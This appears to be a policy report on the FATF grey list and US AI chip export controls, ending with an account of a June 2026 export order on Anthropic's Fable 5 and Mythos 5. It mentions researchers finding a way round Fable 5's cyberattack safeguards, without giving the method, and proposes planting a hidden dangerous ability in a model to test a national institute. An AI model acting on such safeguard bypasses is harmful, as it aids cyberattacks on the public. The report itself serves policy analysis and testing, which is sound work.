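The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should, among other things, criminalise money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income) and make banks check who their customers are. The FATF has about forty members, but regional bodies have extended its standards to a network of more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF 2026), most of which had no part in writing them.

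Governments evaluate each other roughly once a decade. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes a team of about five legal, financial and law-enforcement experts who study the laws of the country under review and then spend about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the team's report and settle the final wording. The report separately rates technical compliance (whether the country's laws and institutions match each recommendation) and effectiveness (whether they work).

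A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing, though it first gets time to improve. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems by set deadlines. The FATF asks other governments to take precautions when dealing with countries on the black list. In October 2026 it called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF also took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list.

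### Why banks act on the list

The grey list does not itself restrict payments. But regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers, and Morse put such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks therefore need a quick way to decide who is risky, and a customer's country is easy to check. Lagarda and Verastegui write that many banks use automated systems that classify countries by risk, and typically update them only when the FATF publishes its decision. A payment that used to go through automatically may then wait for an employee to examine it. Some banks decide that a listed country is not worth the trouble and stop doing business there.

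Banks in the listed country suffer from this and press their own government to reform. Morse found that in the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates for change. She calls this process "unofficial market enforcement". It avoids a problem that the proposed International AI Organization would face, because each bank acts to protect itself and no government has to sacrifice its own trade to punish a violator.

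### Did listing change laws?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concluded that FATF listing led banks to move money away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of countries with strong laws against terrorist financing. Morse counted about 20 countries with such laws in 2009 and more than 100 about six years later. The FATF began its present listing system in 2010, so the timing is consistent with that conclusion.

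An earlier blacklist worked even faster. In 2000 the FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions and listed 15, according to *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi, 2021). The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met all its demands. Nershi attributes this success mainly to coercion by powerful governments, because the FATF's members had threatened economic restrictions of their own.

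Nershi also tested whether blacklisting harmed countries' economies. She compared each listed country with a "synthetic" one, a weighted average of similar countries that the FATF had not listed. In a third of her sample, blacklisting contributed to lower GDP per person over the next decade. Poor countries were almost unaffected, while richer ones with large service sectors lost more. An offshore banking centre has much more to lose if foreign banks pull back than a country that does little business with them.

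### How much does grey-listing cost?

Estimates for the modern grey list range from a very large loss to none that researchers can detect.

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country is gray-listed. To separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, they controlled for the variables that best predicted inflows and those that best predicted listing, which an algorithm selected from 2,842 candidates.

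Lagarda and Verastegui used similar methods at the Inter-American Development Bank and found a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a quarter would receive $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less in each quarter around the time of listing. Kida and Paetzold's figure, also based on quarterly GDP, would mean a fall of $7.6 billion.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that listing had any general effect. In the version they published in 2024, they re-examined Morse's finding that bank lending to listed countries fell by about 15 per cent. Gaps in the economic data had left Morse with only ten of 47 listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance dropped the control variables, which had made little difference in the small sample, so that they could include every country. The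 estimated fall shrank to about 3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Study | Listed countries in the main estimate | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 | Bank lending about 15% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 28 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 | Bank lending about 3% lower, not significant |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Up to 45 | Banking and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

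The re-examination of Morse's result showed that the choice of countries explains part of the disagreement. The length of the period studied also matters. Kida and Paetzold counted a country as affected from three quarters before its listing to three quarters after. Their estimate fell to 4.8 per cent when they used one quarter on each side and rose to 8.2 per cent when they used four. A longer period includes investors who leave early because they expect a listing, but it also includes the effects of the country's other troubles at the time. Only about 0.7 per cent of their observations involved grey-listing, so a few unusual cases could have had a large influence on the estimate.

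The studies also measure different things. Research by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which Kida and Paetzold review, counted payments between 2004 and 2014 and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer from abroad. A bank could refuse thousands of small transfers without much changing the total value of its lending.

Case-Ruchala and Nance's null result is weaker than it looks. They also used a newer method designed for countries that enter the list at different times, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for bank lending, from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, is too wide to rule out Morse's original estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui's figure is probably the best available guide, because they included many more listings than Kida and Paetzold and found a similar drop of 1.2 to 1.4 points when they looked only for a sudden change at publication,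 though quarterly data can place that change only to within three months.

### A threat that governments believe

Case-Ruchala and Nance also asked compliance experts how banks choose their customers. Large banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed information about individual clients from specialist companies. An influential group of global banks publishes a 107-question form for assessing other banks. Nine of the questions mention the FATF, but none are about its lists. This is in some tension with the automated systems that Lagarda and Verastegui describe, though a listing could trigger extra checks without being the main reason a bank accepts or rejects a customer.

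If the financial damage is small, governments may be reforming because they believe in a threat that seldom materialises. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth". According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), businesses and civil society groups have cited the likely economic harm to push governments to comply, and governments have cited it to weaken opposition to new laws.

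However, the studies may understate how well the threat of listing works. A country with a large financial sector has the strongest reason to reform before the FATF lists it, so the countries that end up on the list may be those with less to lose.

### Laws without enforcement

The FATF has been much better at spreading laws than at getting governments to enforce them. Nershi reports that 96 per cent of countries comply or largely comply with its recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet she cites experiments in which researchers posed as suspicious customers to test whether firms carried out the required identity checks. The compliance rate was 52 per cent in Britain and only 30 per cent in the United States, which helped to found the FATF and has never been on its grey list.

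Nershi looked for a more direct measure of enforcement in records of cryptocurrency trades. If traders split their transactions to stay below a legal threshold, trades will bunch just under it. She found that countries differed in how strictly they enforced a new rule for cryptocurrency exchanges, and concluded that existing evaluations do not measure enforcement adequately.

There is also little evidence that anti-money-laundering laws have reduced crime enough to justify their cost. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept or confiscate between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. They point out that these estimates leave out deterrence, because some people may give up a crime if they can't easily hide the money. Nobody knows how large that effect is.

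The cost is hardest for poor countries to bear. Al Jarani argues that they can't spare the resources to apply the rules but can't risk a listing either. According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, the political scientist J. C. Sharman's book *The Money Laundry* considers the policy "functionally useless but symbolically valuable" to developing countries, which adopt it to reassure powerful outsiders. A government with too few police officers may sensibly pass the law but spend its money on other things rather than on enforcing it.

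The laws can still be useful despite this criticism. In *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (2009), Sharman and a colleague treat the systems as a luxury good for poor countries but ask how those countries could use them against corruption. The laws give officials access to much more financial information. An honest prosecutor could use it against a minister with unexplained wealth, but it is much less useful if the minister controls the prosecutor.

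### Who loses banking services

Banks consider the cost of checking a customer as well as the danger the customer poses. Suppose extra checks on any client in a listed country cost a bank $8,000 a year. The bank will close the account of a small charity that earns it $5,000 a year but keep a mining company that earns it $500,000, even if the company is far more likely to be laundering money.

Listing also affects families who depend on relatives abroad. Morse said that sending money to the Philippines became much more expensive while the country was on the list. People who can't use banks may turn to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrency, which are harder for authorities to monitor. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of such transfers in the unexplained part of countries' balance of payments. It increased slightly, but far too little to account for the fall in recorded inflows, so most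 of the missing money apparently did not enter the countries at all.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows after leaving the list, probably because banks must pay again to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that expects only a partial recovery has less to gain from completing the reforms needed to leave the list.

### The United Arab Emirates

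The FATF put the United Arab Emirates on its grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024. *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains that the European Commission must identify high-risk countries for the EU. Soon after the FATF removed the country from its list, the Commission proposed removing it from the EU's list too. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in April 2024, partly because members thought the country was not doing enough to stop people from evading sanctions on Russia. The EU opened trade talks with the Emirates in May 2025. The Commission proposed the removal again the following month, and this time Parliament allowed it.

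The timing is reason to suspect that trade influenced the second attempt, but it is not proof. The Commission could also say it was following the FATF's technical judgement, which had not changed since 2024.

Peer review makes such bargaining harder. Before the FATF removes a country from a list, a team visits, mainly to check that the country has carried out the reforms in its action plan, and the other members must agree. A friendly government can argue for removal but can't grant it on its own, as the Commission could have done for Switzerland. However, the FATF's standards do not cover European sanctions on Russia, so its experts had no duty to settle the concern the Parliament raised.

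The FATF has also put pressure on its own members. Morse said the FATF threatened to suspend Turkey when the country was slow to change its laws. Members seem less likely to threaten the United States with suspension, because its banking system gives the lists much of their force.

### What the FATF has changed

The FATF presents grey-listing as cooperation rather than punishment. FATF's *grey list* (2026) describes the listed countries as actively working with the organization to fix their problems. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to everyone in those countries, and it tells them not to cut off whole classes of customers. This is a fair account of the rules, but banks still have a reason to drop harmless customers, because they risk a fine if they ignore the list and usually face no penalty for dropping someone.

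Some of its reforms address the critics' complaints more directly. In October 2024 the FATF decided to give priority, in most cases, to richer countries and those with larger financial sectors when choosing which to review for listing, and to leave out the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk. It has also invited Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica to attend meetings as guests (FATF 2025), although guests have less influence than members.

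A new round of evaluations began in late 2025 with Belgium and Malaysia. Lagarda and Verastegui expect countries to find it harder to do well because the new round puts more emphasis on effectiveness. The greater emphasis is right if evaluators can tell whether a system works, but Nershi's findings give reason to doubt that they can do so from official records and a short visit.

### A public list for AI

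Cloud companies and chip suppliers could enforce a list of countries with inadequate AI oversight in much the same way. There are far fewer of them than there are banks, so regulators could watch them more closely. But banks screen their customers because regulators fine banks that don't. Without a similar duty, a cloud company would have little reason to turn away paying customers from listed countries.

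The rules would also need to keep companies from being too cautious. A cloud provider might drop every university and start-up in a listed country and keep only the one large developer whose business covered the cost of extra checks. That developer's models would probably be the most dangerous. The rules could prevent this by requiring checks only above a certain amount of computing power.

Deciding which countries belong on the list would be the hardest part. To judge enforcement as well as statutes, the certifier could adapt the experiments on money laundering. Testers could pose as customers and try to rent enough chips for a large training run without the required licence. They could also give a country's testing institute a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the institute found it. A cloud company cannot discover such failures itself, so any errors in the list would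 carry over into its enforcement.

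## United States licences for exporting AI chips

The United States can decide who buys the most advanced chips, so it does not need banks or cloud companies to enforce its conditions on AI. Since January 2025 it has tried several ways of using that power over other countries. Its conditions have concerned security, smuggling and investment rather than the safety of AI development.

### Why American rules reach chips made abroad

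Only a few companies design the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and the most important of them, Nvidia, is American. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other companies build them into servers elsewhere in Asia. A chip can travel from Taiwan to a data centre in Brazil without entering the United States.

American export law can cover chips made abroad under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a product that comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Chip factories depend heavily on American tools, so the rule can also cover chips designed by foreign companies. The controls still apply after delivery if the buyer sends the chip to another country or transfers it to a new owner in the same country.

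For AI chips, this rule at first covered only shipments to certain groups of countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended it to the whole world. In November 2026 the government abolished most of the Diffusion Rule but kept that extension, according to Morrison Foerster. The government therefore still has the legal reach it would need for another global licensing scheme, though it has given up its first.

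### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. The rule divided countries into three groups.

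- Eighteen allies kept nearly free access. They were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained subject to the existing strict controls, as did Macau.
- Every other country got a limited allowance, which its government or its companies could increase by making promises about security.

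A buyer in an allied country needed no licence but had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from non-allied countries. It also could not rent those companies enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Like the EU's limits on onward transfer of personal data, these conditions were meant to stop approved countries from becoming a route to unapproved ones.

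BIS measured allowances in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when BIS wrote the rule, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

### Malaysia's allowance under the rule

Malaysia was in the middle group. Between 2025 and 2027, BIS would normally have approved licences for Malaysian buyers until the country had 790 million TPP, and then refused them. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 50,000 H100s, the same figure as in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. Malaysia also had several other ways to get chips.

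| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for the whole country | 100,000 |
| An approved "national" data-centre operator | 5.064 billion TPP for each company by 2027 | 320,000 |
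| An approved "universal" operator from an allied country or the United States | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power | 70,000 if it has a million |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports a White House estimate that matches the first conversion. Universal operators also had to keep at least three-quarters of their computing power within the United States and the allied group, and American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

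The national cap was much less restrictive than it looked. A promise from the Malaysian government could have brought in 50,000 more chips, but approval for a single Malaysian company could have brought in more than six times as many, and these did not count towards the cap. However, the company could lose its approval if either the US or the Malaysian government cancelled an arrangement between them.

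BIS set the quota for national operators about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Even under the ordinary cap, Malaysia could have completed 10^26 training operations in about 58 days by running all 50,000 H100s in one data centre at 40 per cent of their top speed. That number of operations was BIS's threshold for controlling a closed model's weights, although it expected the most advanced models to need more compute over time.

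ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticised the rule for giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allowance. The cap works out at one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for about every 16 Solomon Islanders. An equal cap makes more sense as a security measure than as a way to share the benefits of AI, because a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model is as worrying in a small country as in a large one.

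### What governments and companies had to promise

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the eighteen allies. Their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion, which means sending chips on to forbidden users, and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security and foreign-policy interests. Neither reason concerns how a country regulates AI developers.

The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, but only ten were on the list. Germany was included, while Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece were among the 17 left out. If AI safety law had been the test, all 27 should have passed or failed together, apart from differences in enforcement.

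A government in the middle group could double its cap by committing to protect advanced chips in line with American national security interests. BIS left the details to negotiation. It had already set a similar condition in October 2024, when it created a faster route for approved data centres and required the host country to assure the American government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

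The security requirements for companies were far more specific. Server rooms could not have windows, and the operator needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An accredited outside auditor had to certify the data centre's cybersecurity every year. Operators had to store the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them. They also had to check their owners for Chinese influence, track chips in transit and bar people who had worked for the Chinese government or army from entering unescorted.

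These precautions have some value for AI safety, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. BIS also argued that slowing the spread of chips and weights would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. But the security rules did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay its release. A Malaysian operator could have met all of them while its customer trained a model that gave good advice on making a pathogen.

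The rule also exempted open-weight models, because BIS thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used American models through an interface, but the government departed from that policy in June 2026.

### From fixed caps to negotiated deals

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also said the rule had hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", the research company Kharon reported. Nvidia had also opposed the rule.

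The government did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore a rule still on the books.

Meanwhile the administration negotiated with individual countries, most prominently in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to prevent chips from being diverted, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those they built at home. Journalists reported a preliminary understanding that would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed it about 50,000 over three years, though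 approved operators could have imported many more.

The first large approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Because a GB300 is much more powerful than an H100, each company's allowance exceeded the computing power that the old cap had allowed its whole country.

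The president established the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to extend this commercial approach to more countries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with financing and diplomacy. Each package must include measures to secure the models and systems against attack, and it still needs any required export licences. A country does not qualify for the programme by improving its AI safety law.

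### Chips for China

In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips there. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, falls within both limits. A year earlier, the Biden administration had proposed to ration such chips for Malaysia.

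The buyer had to check its own customers so that banned users could not reach the chips remotely. BIS also wanted a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Before each shipment left the United States, an independent laboratory had to test it to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but no one had to test the models that the buyer would train on them.

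Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips may be slower to switch to Chinese ones, which would preserve some American leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* countered that the new conditions were hard to enforce and that the sales would help China develop better frontier models. The sales could plausibly have both effects.

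The change also made the policy harder to explain to other countries. A middle-group government could reasonably ask why it should accept strict conditions to keep chips out of China when Washington was willing to sell some of the same chips to China directly.

### The withdrawn draft of 2026

BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. For orders above about 200,000 chips, the draft would have required assurances from the buyer's government and matching investment in American AI. It would have turned the terms of the Emirati deal into something like a general policy. On 13 March the White House announced that BIS had withdrawn the draft, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

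The draft came closer than the individual deals to a condition that any country could read in advance and decide whether to meet. But the investment requirement would have favoured rich countries such as the Emirates, which can finance a data centre in Texas for each one they build in Abu Dhabi. Kenya can't do that, however carefully it regulates AI. Matching investment also does nothing to reduce the danger from a large cluster, and a government that has received billions of dollars from a buyer may be less willing to cut off supply if that buyer breaks its promises.

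Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would also have withheld large chip shipments from governments that failed to meet a condition. The draft shows that American officials were willing to consider that mechanism, but with conditions about money and security instead of safety regulation.

### Renting chips in a third country

A Chinese developer that cannot import the best chips can try to rent them. Suppose it wants 10,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Shanghai but has no chance of getting a licence. A company in Singapore could buy the chips and install them in Malaysia. The developer would then send its data there over the internet, train its model and download the weights, without the chips ever entering China.

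A developer that moves its training to a country where it can still get American computing power is regime shopping. This works especially well with compute because the developer can use it remotely, without moving its staff or offices. American officials had long held that remote access was not an export, and the Institute for Security and Technology called such access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips.

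In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips even if it operates outside China (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore not buy them without a licence. But the developer could still use chips owned by an unrelated company by becoming its customer.

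The House of Representatives tried to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not passed it when a scandal over one cloud company came to dominate the debate.

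That company, Megaspeed International of Singapore, provided Chinese companies with computing power from chips in South-East Asia, including Malaysia. American officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China, a separate act that would be plainly illegal. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule that followed within days as the first policy response to the affair.

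### The November 2026 rule

The rule took effect on 19 November. Besides removing most of the Diffusion Rule, it added licence requirements of two kinds.

The first kind depends on the data centre's customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later, whatever the supplier originally intended. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

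The threshold is low, since 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The rule therefore restricts much more than frontier training, including a Chinese company's efforts to adapt models or serve them to many customers abroad.

A developer might still split its work by renting 700 chips from each of twenty separate operators, 14,000 in total. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system, so one operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between buildings. Twenty unconnected operators would be harder to catch. Training one large model across them would be slow, but the developer could run twenty copies of a finished model quite easily.

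The second kind of licence depends on the destination. Exporters now need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule describes these five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with the same security and customer checks has to apply for one.

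Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The government warned that operators who failed to comply might "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which leaves operators unsure about their past business.

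According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the consultancy SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, and expected Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China as a result. It also estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, or twenty times the ordinary allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given Malaysia. Such estimates are uncertain because smuggling is hidden, but even a quarter of that number would show that controls at the point of sale had serious gaps.

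### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia has a lot at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its government said within days that operators must follow the American rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements, and that it was investigating alleged re-exports.

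By 1 December Malaysia's position was more qualified. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The same day, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without proper records of the customers.

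The minister's request is reasonable, and it shows a practical weakness in relying on a foreign government for enforcement. The officials who are supposed to monitor the chips know less about who bought them than American exporters and BIS do. Belfield's registry, in which every seller would report each transfer, was meant to solve this problem.

Malaysia's quick response also suggests that pressure on chip supplies can change what governments do. But the pressure changed how Malaysia handles diversion, because that is the reason for the licence requirement. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or further licence rules. Malaysia could avoid those penalties by keeping better track of chips, but not by passing a law that requires developers to test their models.

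### The case for bargaining

Speed is a clear advantage of negotiated access over a formal adequacy system. The Emirates made their main commitments within days of the decision to drop the Diffusion Rule, whereas Brazil received an EU adequacy finding more than seven years after passing its data law. AI chips improve so quickly that a fixed allowance can be out of date before a country qualifies for it. A negotiator can also ask each country for what it is best placed to provide, such as better customs checks in Malaysia or stricter ownership rules in the Gulf.

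Deals also spread American technology. A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips will need replacements, software and support for years, so Washington keeps some influence after the first shipment. If the United States refuses to sell, the country may buy Chinese chips instead, and Washington will have no say in how they are used. This argument is strongest for countries with the money to buy elsewhere, and weaker where Chinese companies can't yet supply chips of the same quality or in the same quantity.

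The United States has made deals quickly but has been slower to enforce them. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, reported by ABC News, that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The rule to close the wider gap came almost a year and a half later.

### The case against bargaining

Foreign governments can't easily plan for US criteria that keep changing. In less than two years, the United States offered extra chips in exchange for security assurances, abandoned that offer, gave large allowances to countries that promised investment, and drafted a general investment condition that it withdrew within about two weeks. Brazil and Singapore then faced a new licence requirement because of diversion risks.

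A government that doubts an offer will last has good reason to wait for the next policy instead of paying for a better system to track its chips.

Diplomacy adds to the uncertainty. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the disagreement between the Commerce and Treasury departments. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and one specialist told Stan he had never seen such an arrangement. Other governments can infer that the office that assesses their controls does not necessarily decide what happens to them, though there may be good reasons to involve the Treasury and the Council in such an important decision.

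The more basic objection is that none of these policies rewarded safety rules. Under the inequality for compliance, a government passes a safety law to obtain chips only if it expects the law to improve its chances, and American policy gave governments no reason to expect that. Even a law that imposed almost no burden would not have been worth passing for the sake of the chips. A government with limited staff would have done better to assign them to customs or to courting American investors.

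Adding a safety condition to the Diffusion Rule would not have been administratively difficult, because the rule already provided for assurances between governments, outside auditors and penalties for operators who broke their promises. BIS could have asked a host country to require tests for dangerous abilities before anyone used a large cluster to train a frontier model. American negotiators would then have had to explain why developers at home could get the chips without facing the same requirement. This inconsistency would have weakened their position both in the negotiations and in trade law.

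## The June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to a running AI model for the first time. The order covered every foreigner, whether they lived in Beijing, Paris or San Francisco. American chip licences, by contrast, distinguish between buyers and destinations.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and their report reached the government.

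On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive either model. The requirement covered foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

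On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The government approved access for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

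By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious weaknesses and computing power for testing. DW reported that Lutnick's letter said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. He said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

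### Treating hosted access as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, as it had often done for chips. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rule-making. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this one cited two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

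Neither power was enough unless the model itself was a controlled technology and letting a foreigner use it counted as releasing that technology. If a designer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to correct some code, the designer receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. This is not an export under the department's earlier opinions on cloud software, but under the June letter the designer has received a controlled item.

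Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that such an order might control: the models' weights, their dangerous answers, and all access to them. The weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem. The government could also control dangerous answers, since the law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code might qualify, but the Lyon designer's corrected web page would not. To justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

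Mayer Brown had further doubts. The letter did not specify which controlled items the models were necessary for. The House's Remote Access Security Act suggests that legislators thought the department lacked power over remote access. The military-intelligence provision concerns only particular countries, but the letter applied to Canadians as well as Russians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

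The order's worldwide scope looks like its weakest part legally. An order limited to China and Russia would have fit the second power much better, although the question about remote access would have remained. The government withdrew the requirement after eighteen days, which made it less likely that a court would settle the matter before another administration tried the same thing.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

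David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. In his account, as Rozenshtein recounts it, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

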